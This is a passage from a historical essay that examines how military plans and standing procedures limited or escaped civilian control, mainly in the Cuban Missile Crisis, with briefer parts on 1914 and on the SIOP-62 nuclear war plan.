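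No army mobilized on its own authority in 1914. But Wilhelm and Nicholas both rejected war during the crisis, and their advisers changed their minds. Nicholas's advisers relied partly on what the general staff said about the railways. A government can also decide freely to fight and still have little choice about where the fighting starts. When Germany's leaders went to war over a crisis in the Balkans, their only current plan sent most of the army into Belgium and France. The invasion of Belgium gave the British government its clearest reason to enter the war.

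Earlier crises also suggest that the plans alone were not enough to cause the war. In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Levy and the historian William Mulligan compared July 1914 with crises that ended without a general war. In the winter of 1912–13, during the First Balkan War, Russia and Austria-Hungary kept extra troops under arms near their common frontier for months, then stood them down. Their armies already depended on railways and reservists. The comparison is imperfect for Germany because Moltke had not yet cancelled the eastern plan when that crisis began.

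## What Kennedy was offered in October 1962

When President Kennedy saw the photographs of the missile sites on 16 October 1962, the American armed forces already had plans to bomb Cuba, to blockade it, and to invade it either at short notice or after weeks of preparation. They had no plan to destroy only the missiles, the option Kennedy and most of his advisers first wanted. Allison argues that the Air Force could have carried out such a strike but, because of its routines, did not offer the president that option.

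### The plans on the shelf

Most of the planning came from a wish to overthrow Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader. In the spring of 1961, Operation Plan (OPLAN) 312 was a plan to overthrow him by force, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. The Marine Corps Association reports that in early 1962 Admiral Robert Dennison, the head of Atlantic Command, had his staff write a faster version of the existing invasion plan and a new OPLAN 312 limited to an air strike and the defense of the American base at Guantánamo.

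Shortly before the U-2 flight of 14 October, Major General F. T. Unger of the Joint Staff summarized the forces each plan required. The preparation time for the larger invasion comes from an April 1962 Joint Chiefs paper, which The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents, has summarized.

| Plan | Origin | Forces | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike (OPLAN 312) | Early 1962, under revision in October | 450 to 500 aircraft | Ready by 22 October |
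| Deliberate invasion (OPLAN 314) | 1961, amended in 1962 | 49,000 troops on the first day, 80,000 by day 16 | 18 days of preparation |
| Fast invasion (OPLAN 316) | Early 1962 | 32,000 troops at first, 80,000 by about day 18 | Five to seven days |
| Blockade | Part of OPLANs 314 and 316 | 24 to 36 destroyers and a carrier task force | Not settled on 17 October |

Civilians had asked for much of this readiness. In a memo on 21 September, Kennedy told Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to make sure the plans for Cuba were up to date. The memo is in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 2 October McNamara sent the Joint Chiefs a list of six situations that might require force, including the arrival of Soviet-bloc offensive weapons in Cuba. The next day the commander of the Atlantic Fleet ordered his subordinates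 to prepare a blockade force. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, a report by the chief of naval operations, adds that planners moved a landing exercise from November to mid-October to disguise the preparations.

The blockade was the least finished of the four options. On 17 October an assistant to General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the cables on Cuba and found that the blockade plans, the rules of engagement and the time needed to set up a blockade all required more thought. Kennedy chose the blockade anyway, so he did not simply take the option that the staffs had prepared best.

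### From the missiles to "the whole job"

On the White House tape of 16 October, Kennedy's first reaction was that the United States would certainly have to take out the missiles. The same day, the Joint Chiefs agreed among themselves that they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Taylor told Kennedy that no strike would destroy every missile, and that the bombing would have to continue as long as new targets turned up.

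General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, brought a detailed plan to the White House on Sunday, 21 October. McNamara's record of the meeting, Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), gives the figures. The plan's stated purpose was to destroy the known missiles, but five anti-aircraft missile sites protected them. Sweeney assigned eight aircraft to each of those sites and twelve to each of three airfields from which Soviet-built MIG fighters could take off. He raised the total of 76 aircraft to about 100 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) to allow for replacements. He then assigned six aircraft to each of 32 to 36 missile launchers, which added another 250 sorties or so. The strike on the missiles therefore required about 350 sorties before he added any other targets.

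In this version, the aircraft over the airfields would attack the MIGs only if they took off. Sweeney strongly recommended destroying them on the ground, together with the IL-28 bombers that the Soviet Union had also sent to Cuba. This would raise the total to 500 sorties.

Unger had given a similar figure, 450 to 500 aircraft, for the existing plan before anyone in Washington had seen a photograph of a missile site. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one aircraft can fly several sorties. Still, their similarity supports Allison's suspicion that the Air Force was adapting a campaign it already wanted to fight. However, Sweeney could justify his total target by target, and half of it was for the launchers.

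The officers were not alone in enlarging the strike. Kennedy agreed that if he ordered one, it should probably include the MIGs and the IL-28s. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, recorded this more firmly in the CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President, Attorney General, Secretary McNamara, General Taylor*, as a decision that any strike must at least cover the missile sites, the airfields and the necessary anti-aircraft sites. At a meeting that began about half an hour later, Taylor told the other Chiefs that the president wanted to do "the whole job" if he struck at all, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. (An unnamed note-taker copied these extracts by hand in 1976, and the original transcripts have apparently since been destroyed, so nobody can check the wording.)

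Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara also told Kennedy that more strikes would have to follow on later days and that these would lead "inevitably" to an invasion. The proposal kept growing after he announced the blockade. Time reports that on 27 October the Chiefs recommended a strike of 1,080 sorties on the first day, followed by an invasion.

### How many missiles would survive

Allison writes that Sweeney told Kennedy the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 percent effectiveness. In McNamara's notes, the figure comes from Taylor, who said the best the military could offer was to destroy 90 percent of the known missiles. According to the notes, Sweeney said he was certain the strike would be "successful", but it would probably not destroy all of them even in the best conditions.

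The missiles that had not been found mattered more than the strike's expected success rate. Intelligence officers had located about 30 missiles but assumed that Cuba had about 48, because a ship they believed was carrying missiles had made enough trips to deliver that many. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of the known missiles would have left about 21 on the island, including the 18 that nobody had found. Even destroying every known missile would have left about 18.

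Those figures somewhat overstate the danger, since a missile needs a launcher. Officials estimated that Cuba had equipment for about 40 launchers, and the strike could have included 32 of them. But CIA officials thought that between 8 and 12 missiles were already operational. Their crews needed two and a half to four hours' notice to fire, including a final countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. The first wave of aircraft would have given 10 minutes' warning and the second 40. If the first wave had missed a missile that was ready for its countdown, the crew might have had time to launch it before the second wave arrived.

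### The dispute over "mobile" missiles

Allison blames the estimate on the Air Force's classification of the medium-range missiles as "mobile", which led planners to conclude that destroying them would require extensive bombing. According to Allison, the planners therefore dismissed the limited strike and never studied it in detail during the first week. The civilian experts who restudied the strike in the second week found that crews could move and reassemble the missiles, but that this took six days. The missiles were then reclassified as "movable", and a detailed plan for a limited strike joined the list of options at the end of that week, when the blockade was already in force.

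Later evidence supports him on some points. On 30 October the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviets would need seven or eight days to dismantle and move their missiles, bombers, fighters and patrol boats, close to the civilians' figure. The Air Force could also write smaller plans. By 9 November it had one called Hot Plate, in which 24 fighter-bombers would destroy the IL-28s at two airfields. Planners evidently decided that one large plan gave the president too little choice. A later version of OPLAN 312 offered a menu of separate attacks, starting with a single anti-aircraft site, "for added flexibility of response", according to The Black Vault's *Military Contingency Planning*.

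But McNamara's notes contradict Allison's claim that the Air Force never examined the limited strike in the first week. On 21 October, Sweeney presented a plan to strike the missiles and their defenses, with a set number of aircraft for each launcher, before he recommended anything larger. The strike required 350 sorties, so it was hardly surgical, but it was designed for the job Kennedy had described. The notes also contain no argument about mobility. The officers expected bombs to miss some of the known missiles, and they were concerned about the 18 that nobody had found. Reclassifying the missiles' mobility would not have helped locate those 18.

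The label could also have affected whether Kennedy warned Khrushchev before an attack. If the missiles took six days to move, Kennedy could have given a day's warning without expecting the launchers to disappear, and the attack would have looked less treacherous. The State Department's *Paper, October 20* sets out the diplomacy to accompany an air strike but leaves open whether to warn Khrushchev. But a day would have been more than enough time for the crews of the operational missiles to prepare to fire.

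Allison's first account relied on what participants had told journalists and historians, since the White House tapes were still secret. Allison and Zelikow (1999) rewrote all of *Essence of Decision* using the tapes and Soviet files, and renamed Model II "organizational behavior". In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2000) acknowledged the influence of the 1971 edition but argued that the revised one does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

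The 500-sortie air strike fits three explanations, which shows how hard it can be to separate Allison's models. The Chiefs may have preferred a large strike because the Air Force was used to planning large ones, which would fit Model II. They may have asked for a lot to get an invasion, which would fit Model III. Or they may have reasonably judged that a small strike would leave missiles behind.

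### Why Kennedy turned against the strike

Sweeney's briefing is unlikely to have decided the matter, because Kennedy approved the blockade papers on 20 October, the day before he saw Sweeney. By the Navy's account, a consensus had begun to form on the evening of 18 October. The next morning Kennedy met Taylor, McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and they decided that Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, should draw up a limited blockade. Kennedy probably met Sweeney to make sure he was not overlooking a better strike.

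McNamara argued for the blockade at the National Security Council on 20 October. He said it would cause the least trouble with allies and was the only military action compatible with leadership of the free world. It would also avoid a surprise attack, which in his view was contrary to American tradition and might provoke the Soviet Union and lead to general war. The minutes, JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), also list his objections to a blockade, including serious political trouble at home. Kennedy added that more missiles would become operational during a blockade, so both domestic politics and the delay gave him reasons to bomb.

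Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told his brother on 21 October that a strike would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and could lead to nuclear war. McCone agreed with him, though he wanted forces ready for a strike and an invasion.

The moral argument deserves some suspicion. Morgan (2023) points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that insiders loyal to Kennedy dominated the early writing about the crisis, and they had a strong motive to make him look principled. But Taylor, who wanted the strike and had no motive to flatter the White House, gave the same explanation in private. He told the Chiefs that afternoon that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected "the good people at the White House".

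Kennedy also worried about Berlin. When he met the Chiefs on 19 October, Taylor opened by saying that their debates had closely followed those among the president's other advisers, according to the transcript in *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy replied that an attack on Cuba would give Khrushchev an excuse to take West Berlin, which the United States could hardly defend without nuclear weapons. Two days earlier, an advisory group to the Chiefs had judged that the Soviets would stop short of seizing the city. Kennedy had heard the military's more optimistic view but did not share it.

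These reasons depended only partly on the Air Force's plan. A strike by 50 aircraft would still have been a surprise attack and would still have left the hidden missiles intact. Other fears depended on the size of the operation. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, thought an air strike would require further attacks and landings and would kill Soviet technicians, so Khrushchev would have to respond in kind. A smaller strike would have weakened that argument. Kennedy would probably have chosen the blockade even if the Air Force had offered him a smaller strike on the first day, but the decision would have been closer.

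After hearing Sweeney, Kennedy still kept the air strike as an option and ordered the Air Force to be ready from Monday morning through the rest of the week. That afternoon he and his advisers arranged the options in order: a limited blockade, a complete blockade, selected air strikes, and finally an invasion. The military had already planned all of these except the limited blockade.

### From blockade to quarantine

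The Navy's existing blockade plan was meant to prepare for an invasion of Cuba. Unger described a blockade that would cut off the island by air and sea. ExCom members wanted to pressure Khrushchev without starting a war. They considered stopping only offensive weapons, all arms, or all strategic goods including oil, and chose the first option.

Gilpatric set some of the limits. On 19 October he sent the Chiefs a list of questions, including whether the blockade should apply to aircraft and what to do about unidentified submarines. He wanted the Navy to use "minimum force" and sink no ships unless absolutely necessary. The next morning McNamara told Anderson to write the policy papers, a scenario and the instructions for a limited blockade. Anderson's staff started at 9:30 a.m. and sent the papers to the White House at 1:45 p.m. The stated aim was to stop the buildup first and eventually eliminate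 the weapons, with the Organization of American States (OAS) providing a legal framework. McNamara approved the procedures and rules at 10 p.m. on 21 October.

Civilians also changed the operation's name and timing. Until 22 October, officials had called it a "limited sea blockade". Kennedy used the word "quarantine" in his speech because "blockade" implies an act of war, according to a news report from the time, *U.S. Begins Blockade of Cuba; Grim Warning Issued To Russia*. Anderson gave the Chiefs another reason, that the United States could later escalate from a quarantine to a blockade. The State Department wanted to wait for the OAS to react before the Navy stopped any ships, and General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, said he could accept a 24-hour delay. The final proclamation included a grace period, and food and medicine could pass.

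The quarantine used essentially the same mix of forces that the Atlantic Fleet had started to prepare on 3 October. According to the Navy's report, that early work greatly sped up the operation. The Navy said in Puerto Rico that more than 40 ships and 20,000 men assembled for the Caribbean exercises were sustaining the blockade. Without them, the plan drafted in four hours on a Saturday could not have been carried out.

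However, the purpose was new, and it required new limits. Kennedy wanted to let harmless cargo through and give Khrushchev time to back down, whereas an admiral preparing an invasion wants to stop everything and has no reason to give the enemy time to think. These limits determined whether the Navy was starting a war or trying to avoid one, though Allison would call them marginal changes to a program. The episode supports both Krasner's view that a president can use one part of a program without the rest and the planners' view that somebody must have prepared that part.

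The military's existing plans and procedures still limited what Kennedy could achieve. He wanted the missiles removed, but a naval blockade could only stop more from arriving, so he had to bargain for their removal while threatening an air strike and an invasion.

Revising the quarantine took little time once the ships were at sea. Around midday on 25 October, McNamara and Gilpatric asked Admiral William Lee and Captain William Houser for ways to tighten it, because work on the missile sites was continuing. The two officers finished a paper in three "furious" hours. They proposed banning more goods, stopping ships within a few miles of Cuba, and forbidding submarines to travel submerged.

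## What the forces did under standing procedures in October 1962

After Kennedy chose the blockade, thousands of sailors, pilots and missile crews either carried it out or went on with unrelated work. They followed procedures, most of which he had never read. Krasner concedes that presidents have less power when a decision is carried out than when they make it, so the blockade's execution is a good place to look for routines that escaped control.

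An incident counts here as controlled if the forces did roughly what a leader wanted and the leader had either approved the procedure or could have stopped it in time. It counts as corrected if it went against a leader's wishes and a leader then limited the damage. It counts as lucky if nobody who could have stopped it knew in time, or if a harmless outcome depended on chance or on one person's judgment.

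The fullest account of the naval side is Bouchard's dissertation, *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (1988), which draws on Navy records and on letters and interviews from more than thirty officers. Bouchard found that Kennedy refused to execute any of the standing plans for Cuba, even their preparatory phases. Kennedy instead approved individual steps from them, such as sending a Marine brigade from California to the Caribbean. He seems to have feared that starting a plan would create pressure to finish it. Because he approved steps individually, the Joint Chiefs had to send long, detailed instructions rather than one-line orders, which overloaded military communications. Bouchard considers this overload the most severe management problem of the crisis.

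### Stopping ships

On the evening of 24 October, McNamara went to Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room in the Pentagon, and questioned Admiral Anderson harshly. In Allison's account, he asked who would make the first interception, whether Russian-speaking officers were on board, and what Anderson would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved a manual of Navy regulations and shouted that it was all in there. McNamara replied that he did not care what John Paul Jones, a naval hero of the Revolutionary War, would have done. Anderson suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

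Allison uses the quarrel between McNamara and Admiral Anderson to show a navy resisting civilian control, but the two men disagreed less about the procedure than it seems, since McNamara had approved it three days earlier. A ship that ignored signals would get a warning shot across the bow, then, if necessary, a shot at the rudder. Bouchard says the manual Anderson cited must have been *Law of Naval Warfare*, since the Navy's regulations had no guidance on blockades. He thinks the quarrel was mainly personal. Still, McNamara was right to ask about Russian speakers. One captain remembered seven interpreters arriving on his cruiser for distribution to the fleet. They were probably the only ones for the nineteen ships that might have had to board a Soviet vessel on the first day.

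Civilian leaders tightened their control over boardings as the crisis went on. Kennedy first approved a list of ships for the Navy to board from 10 a.m. on 24 October. When he heard that Soviet ships seemed to have stopped, he ordered a pause of at least an hour, and the fleet then received orders to watch the ships without boarding them. From that point, no naval commander could board a ship of any nationality on his own authority. On 26 October, two destroyers stopped the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. Kennedy had decided to board it, the sailors followed the manual, and the White House listened by radio without speaking. Allison wrote that political leaders gave orders directly to commanders at sea, but Bouchard found no officer who remembered such an order.

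The White House controlled the boardings, but never under much strain. According to a CIA report that Bouchard cites, the ships carrying suspected weapons had turned back at around noon on 23 October, before Kennedy signed the blockade proclamation. No American captain had to try stopping a ship by firing at its rudder, which might have sunk it.

### The disputed order to move the line

In his memoir of the crisis, Robert Kennedy wrote that the president told McNamara on 23 October to move the blockade line from 800 to 500 miles from Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. The idea came from the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore. Allison argued that the Navy never moved its ships. From the time and place of the *Marucla* boarding, he calculated that the destroyer must have been on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles out. He also noted that a Soviet tanker, the *Vinnitsa*, had reached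 Havana too early to be the first tanker the Navy officially reported meeting. He concluded that naval resistance had probably forced Kennedy to let at least one ship through.

In a 1978 research note, the political scientist Dan Caldwell checked the story against the recorded positions of eleven ships. Bouchard groups the note with the accounts that put the original line at 800 miles, and he finds three errors in it. Only five of the eleven ships had stations on the line. The positions recorded before about 9 a.m. on 24 October are those of ships still on their way from port. Later positions are unreliable because ships often left their stations to refuel or to follow Soviet vessels. If Bouchard is right, we cannot use Caldwell's check to determine whether the Navy obeyed.

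Bouchard used the Navy's orders and situation reports instead. They show that the line was 500 nautical miles from Cuba's eastern tip from 24 October until 30 October, when the Navy moved it to about 280 miles. Allison was therefore right that the line stayed where it was. But the *Vinnitsa* was already well inside it when the blockade began. It also seems unlikely that the Navy disobeyed orders, because charts in the White House showed the position of every ship and McNamara visited Flag Plot at least once a day.

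Bouchard thinks Kennedy asked McNamara to delay the first boardings and suggested moving the line as one way to do it. In his account, they then settled on a simpler rule: the Navy would board no ship outside the 500-mile arc. This gave Khrushchev time and kept the destroyers out of range of Cuban aircraft. Bouchard infers this conversation from what happened next, and some of his witnesses, especially Anderson, had good reason to deny disobeying a president. Robert Kennedy is not a reliable witness to his brother's orders either. He also wrote in his memoir that the president ordered American missiles out of Turkey, when the president had only asked for a study. Kennedy most likely got the delay he wanted, which would mean he kept control of the Navy in this incident.

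### Alert levels and the Jupiter missiles

The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step below the maximum, on 24 October. Wright (2015), in *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that its commander did this without presidential approval and that Kennedy was reportedly furious. That claim is doubtful, because Bouchard counts the alert among the main signals the administration deliberately sent to Moscow. He does mention a narrower allegation, from an article by Scott Sagan, that the command sent its readiness reports uncoded without Kennedy or McNamara knowing. If so, the administration controlled the alert but not its publicity.

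On 22 October, Kennedy told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have a new order sent that nobody fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey without presidential authorization. The Soviet Union might well attack them in reply to an American attack on Cuba, and the missile crews might then fire. The Joint Chiefs thought their standing instructions already covered this, but Kennedy insisted on the new order. This is probably the clearest case of civilian control in the crisis, because he sought out a dangerous procedure before anything had triggered it.

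### Soviet procedures in Cuba

Khrushchev's plan depended on hiding the missiles until they were ready, and Soviet units had standard procedures for concealing launch sites. Yesin, a Soviet general who took part in the operation, says in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody adapted those procedures to Cuba. Only a few General Staff officers planned the deployment, and none of them was a missile specialist. The troops therefore arrived with camouflage nets made for Russian conifer forests. Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink* describes how Igor Statsenko, the commander of the missile division, flew over the island in July 1962 and saw that there were too few palm trees to hide the missiles.

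In photographs from 5 September, an American intelligence officer noticed that anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba stood in the same trapezoid pattern that Soviet forces used at home to protect long-range missiles. According to Allison, this was one of the clues that led analysts to suspect by early October that the area around San Cristóbal held such missiles.

Khrushchev's troops did what they had learned to do at home, which undermined his purpose. He neither controlled this nor had time to correct it. This is good evidence for Allison's argument, but secrecy in Moscow was as much to blame as routine, because it kept out the specialists who might have changed the procedure.

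The second Soviet incident was much more dangerous. On 27 October, a Soviet missile crew shot down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander on the island, was indisposed that day. According to HistoryNet, a mid-ranking officer gave the order to fire without Pliev's authorization. Moscow had not approved it either.

On 23 October Kennedy had agreed to a procedure for attacks on U-2s. If hostile forces clearly attacked one, he would expect a recommendation to retaliate immediately against the site most likely responsible. The decision would be his, or McNamara's if Kennedy could not be reached. The shooting met the conditions, but Kennedy declined to retaliate because he wanted to give Khrushchev time to answer the letter Kennedy was sending him that day. There were no further attacks on American planes.

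Kennedy was able to correct the incident only because he had not delegated the decision. Bouchard calls this the most restrictive rule of engagement in the crisis, since it denied the forces their usual right to fire back. But Kennedy and McNamara expected more attacks, and Bouchard thinks they would have ordered the bombing of Cuban air defenses within a couple of days if more had come.

### The charges dropped near B-59

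Four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Americans knew that submarines were coming but not what they carried.

On 23 October Secretary of Defense McNamara asked how a destroyer could tell a submerged Soviet submarine to surface. The Navy had no such signal for peacetime use, so Vice Admiral Charles Griffin and the Atlantic Fleet's staff devised one. A ship or aircraft would drop four or five small explosive charges, and might add a coded sonar signal. The Navy used the same practice charges in exercises with its own submarines and considered them harmless. McNamara approved the method at once, and the government published it and arranged to deliver it to Moscow. Bouchard points out that it was more aggressive than what the Navy normally did in peacetime.

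Kennedy saw part of the danger. According to a National Security Archive chronology, he asked on the morning of 24 October what would happen if a submarine refused to surface, and said he did not want the Americans' first attack to be on a Russian submarine. McNamara answered that holding back could endanger American ships.

At 4:59 p.m. on 27 October, the destroyer *Beale* dropped practice charges near the submarine B-59. Half an hour later, the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades. The National Security Archive reports that Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio-intercept team, said the explosions felt like "sledgehammers on a metal barrel". According to one account in the chronology, Moscow passed the American signals to its submarines on 25 October, yet the crew still thought at first that they were under attack. Bouchard records that during the pursuit of B-59, which the Navy called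 C-19, the officer in charge of the destroyers asked to drop full-sized depth charges at a distance as a stronger signal, but his immediate superior refused.

B-59 surfaced at about 8:50 p.m. because its batteries were running down. According to the National Security Archive, the worst moment came then, on the conning tower. American planes flew over at 20 to 30 metres with searchlights on and fired their cannon past the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

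Wright instead describes two officers agreeing to fire and Arkhipov overruling them, and Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes a vote among three officers. The stairway version comes largely from the captain of another submarine, who was not there. Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, left out his own role. But in every version, the outcome depended on the luck of Arkhipov being on that boat.

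McNamara supervised this operation about as well as anyone could expect. He noticed the missing procedure, had experts write one and made sure the Soviets heard about it. He did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, and the submariners tried to keep the incident secret for almost forty years. In 1988, Bouchard concluded that no significant incident had occurred between the Navy and Soviet submarines. He was right that the Navy had followed its instructions, but neither he nor the Navy knew how dangerous those instructions had been.

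### A lost U-2 and a test launch

On 27 October an American U-2 from Alaska was collecting air samples near the North Pole for evidence of Soviet nuclear tests, a routine task unrelated to Cuba. The northern lights prevented its pilot, Charles Maultsby, from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to pursue him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. According to the Cold War International History Project's Bulletin (2024), each American fighter carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Wright says that at DEFCON 3 the pilots could decide for themselves whether to use them.

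HistoryNet reports that the plane had entered Soviet airspace 101 minutes before McNamara heard it was missing, and that he told Kennedy four minutes later. Kennedy said that there was always someone "who doesn't get the word". McNamara then stopped further air-sampling flights, but the White House had played no part in bringing this one to a safe end.

During the crisis, the Air Force launched a missile from California without Kennedy's knowledge. When the alert began, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base was waiting for a scheduled test. Crews put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it but left the test missile as it was. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, they fired it over the Pacific as planned, with no further orders from political leaders in Washington.

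Wright thinks Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. But Moscow had no early-warning satellite in 1962, as Arms Control Wonk points out, so the Soviets may not have seen the launch in time to react. The safe outcome was lucky in that nobody had considered the risk, though the launch was probably much less dangerous than the events on B-59.

Another alarm came on 28 October, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. By Wright's account, someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon in the expected place. The office that normally warned the operators about satellites was busy with the crisis. Air-defense headquarters realized the mistake when nothing exploded. (Wright also repeats a story about a mistaken order to launch nuclear cruise missiles from Okinawa,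 but says that its details still need checking.)

### What close supervision missed

Sagan investigated American nuclear operations for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using military records he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The Roanoke Times reported that he found many safety violations and "bizarre and dangerous interactions". In his account of the Vandenberg launch, senior leaders were carefully following the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba while an American missile took off without their knowledge.

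The incidents largely support his argument. Civilians controlled the boardings and the Jupiters, whose procedures they had considered beforehand, but not a weather-dependent flight over the Arctic or a test schedule in California, because neither seemed to be part of the crisis. The alert had made both riskier by arming the fighters in Alaska and putting warheads on the missiles next to the test launch. Krasner could fairly say that this fits his view, since control followed the president's attention. But no president could have read every schedule that a worldwide alert might affect, and attention did not always help, as the B-59 incident shows.

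Defenders of Kennedy's management reply that none of this led to war. Sagan himself says that no incident brought the country to the brink of nuclear disaster. Bouchard looked for cases in which the forces' actions departed from the president's strategy and found only one definite case, the stray U-2. He gives much of the credit to the choice of a blockade, because following ships and submarines is slow and leaves time to stop. Most accidents were harmless. A torpedo fell onto the deck of the aircraft carrier *Essex* without exploding, and on 6 November a Cuban officer watched two Marines crash a truck through the fence at Guantánamo into Cuban territory.

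Leaders on all sides also adjusted. Khrushchev recalled his ships, and Cuban forces had orders not to shoot first, although their anti-aircraft guns fired on low-flying planes on 27 October. But the historian Michael Dobbs, in a report on his research for the United States Institute of Peace, argues that the real danger came from unpredictable events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled.

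The peaceful outcome is weaker evidence that leaders had good control of their forces than it looks. In a hypothetical crisis with ten incidents, each with an independent 3 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. Such a crisis would usually end peacefully despite a roughly one-in-four chance of war, so we cannot tell from one peaceful ending whether the risk was that high or close to zero.

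Leaders' restraint also works only in incidents that reach them. If Savitsky's order had been carried out, Kennedy would probably have first learned of it from a nuclear explosion among his destroyers.

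## How leaders have obtained options that no plan contained

Admiral Anderson's staff wrote the papers for the Cuban quarantine in about four hours, but they were cutting down an existing blockade plan for ships already at sea. Presidents who wanted something further from the existing plans have waited weeks, months or years. The length of the wait depends partly on whether it ends when someone sketches the operation or when a unit could carry it out, which can come much later.

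### One plan for every nuclear war

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the United States plan for general nuclear war from 1960 until 2003. Before that, the Strategic Air Command and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific each planned their own nuclear strikes, often on the same targets. A single staff in Omaha wrote the first version, SIOP-62, which took effect in April 1961. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the planners began with more than 80,000 possible targets and cut them to 3,729 installations, grouped around 1,060 aim points.

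SIOP-62 had 14 "options", but these differed only in how long the forces had to prepare. With 15 minutes' warning, 1,004 aircraft and missiles could launch with 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours or more, 2,244 could launch with 3,267 weapons. All the options would attack a mix of military sites and cities.

In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full force would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population and 16 percent of the Chinese population, about 104 million people in China. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes the estimate and adds that about 2.6 million people would die in Poland, mostly because the Soviet Union had air defenses there. Even if the United States struck first, it would severely damage only about 42 percent of the Soviet long-range nuclear forces.

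The planners' rules for how likely a hit on each target had to be explain much of this destruction. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, put the average chance that a weapon would reach its target and explode at about 57 percent. If weapons fail independently, two give an 81 percent chance that at least one succeeds, three give 92 percent, and four give 97 percent. President Eisenhower had asked for at least 75 percent, which takes two weapons. For targets that directly threatened the United States, the planners wanted 95 percent, which takes four. The stricter requirement could therefore double the number of nuclear explosions without anyone deciding that the country needed a bigger war.

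### Kaysen's 41 bombers

In June 1961 Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to accept a German peace treaty that would change the status of West Berlin, and in August the Berlin Wall went up. American plans for Berlin began with ground attacks to reopen the roads to the city. If those failed, the next step was SIOP-62. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had joined the White House staff that spring, asked whether a president would really order it if Soviet troops beat back three divisions.

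Kaysen worked out an alternative with Harry Rowen, one of McNamara's senior staff, and sent it to General Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, on 5 September. It targeted only the forces that could reach the United States. Kaysen counted 88 aim points: 46 at bomber bases, 26 at the northern airfields where bombers would stop on the way, and 16 at missile sites. The northern airfields could wait an hour, which left 62 points to hit first. In 21 cases, one bomber could hit two neighbouring points within 20 minutes, so 21 bombers would cover 42 points and another 20 would cover the rest, for a total of 41 bombers. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way and raised the number to 55.

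The bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many places and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen thought the raid would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and tell Khrushchev that his cities were safe as long as he spared American ones.

Kaysen's calculation was simple, and several of its assumptions were shaky. He allowed for eight missile sites, but the United States could target only four of them at the time. If a few large Soviet weapons survived and hit New York and Chicago, between 5 and 13 million Americans would die. He wrote that only detailed studies and exercises could show whether the raid would work. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he later called the calculation "back of the envelope" and said that neither he nor Rowen had thought carrying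 out the raid was a good idea.

Some of Kaysen's colleagues objected to writing such a plan at all, because a president who had one might use it. Kaysen thought they had a point but had overlooked the risk that a president who had only a very large plan might use that instead. By the time of the interview, 25 years later, he was less sure that there was any sensible way to fight a limited nuclear war.

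### Why Lemnitzer would not divide the plan

On 13 September General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 and explained that the planners had designed it "for execution as a whole". Later bombers would fly through gaps that earlier weapons had opened in the Soviet air defenses, so removing early targets from the plan would endanger the later crews. Once the president gave the order, the staff had no quick way to rework the routes and timings. Aircraft and missiles held back from the attack might not survive for later use.

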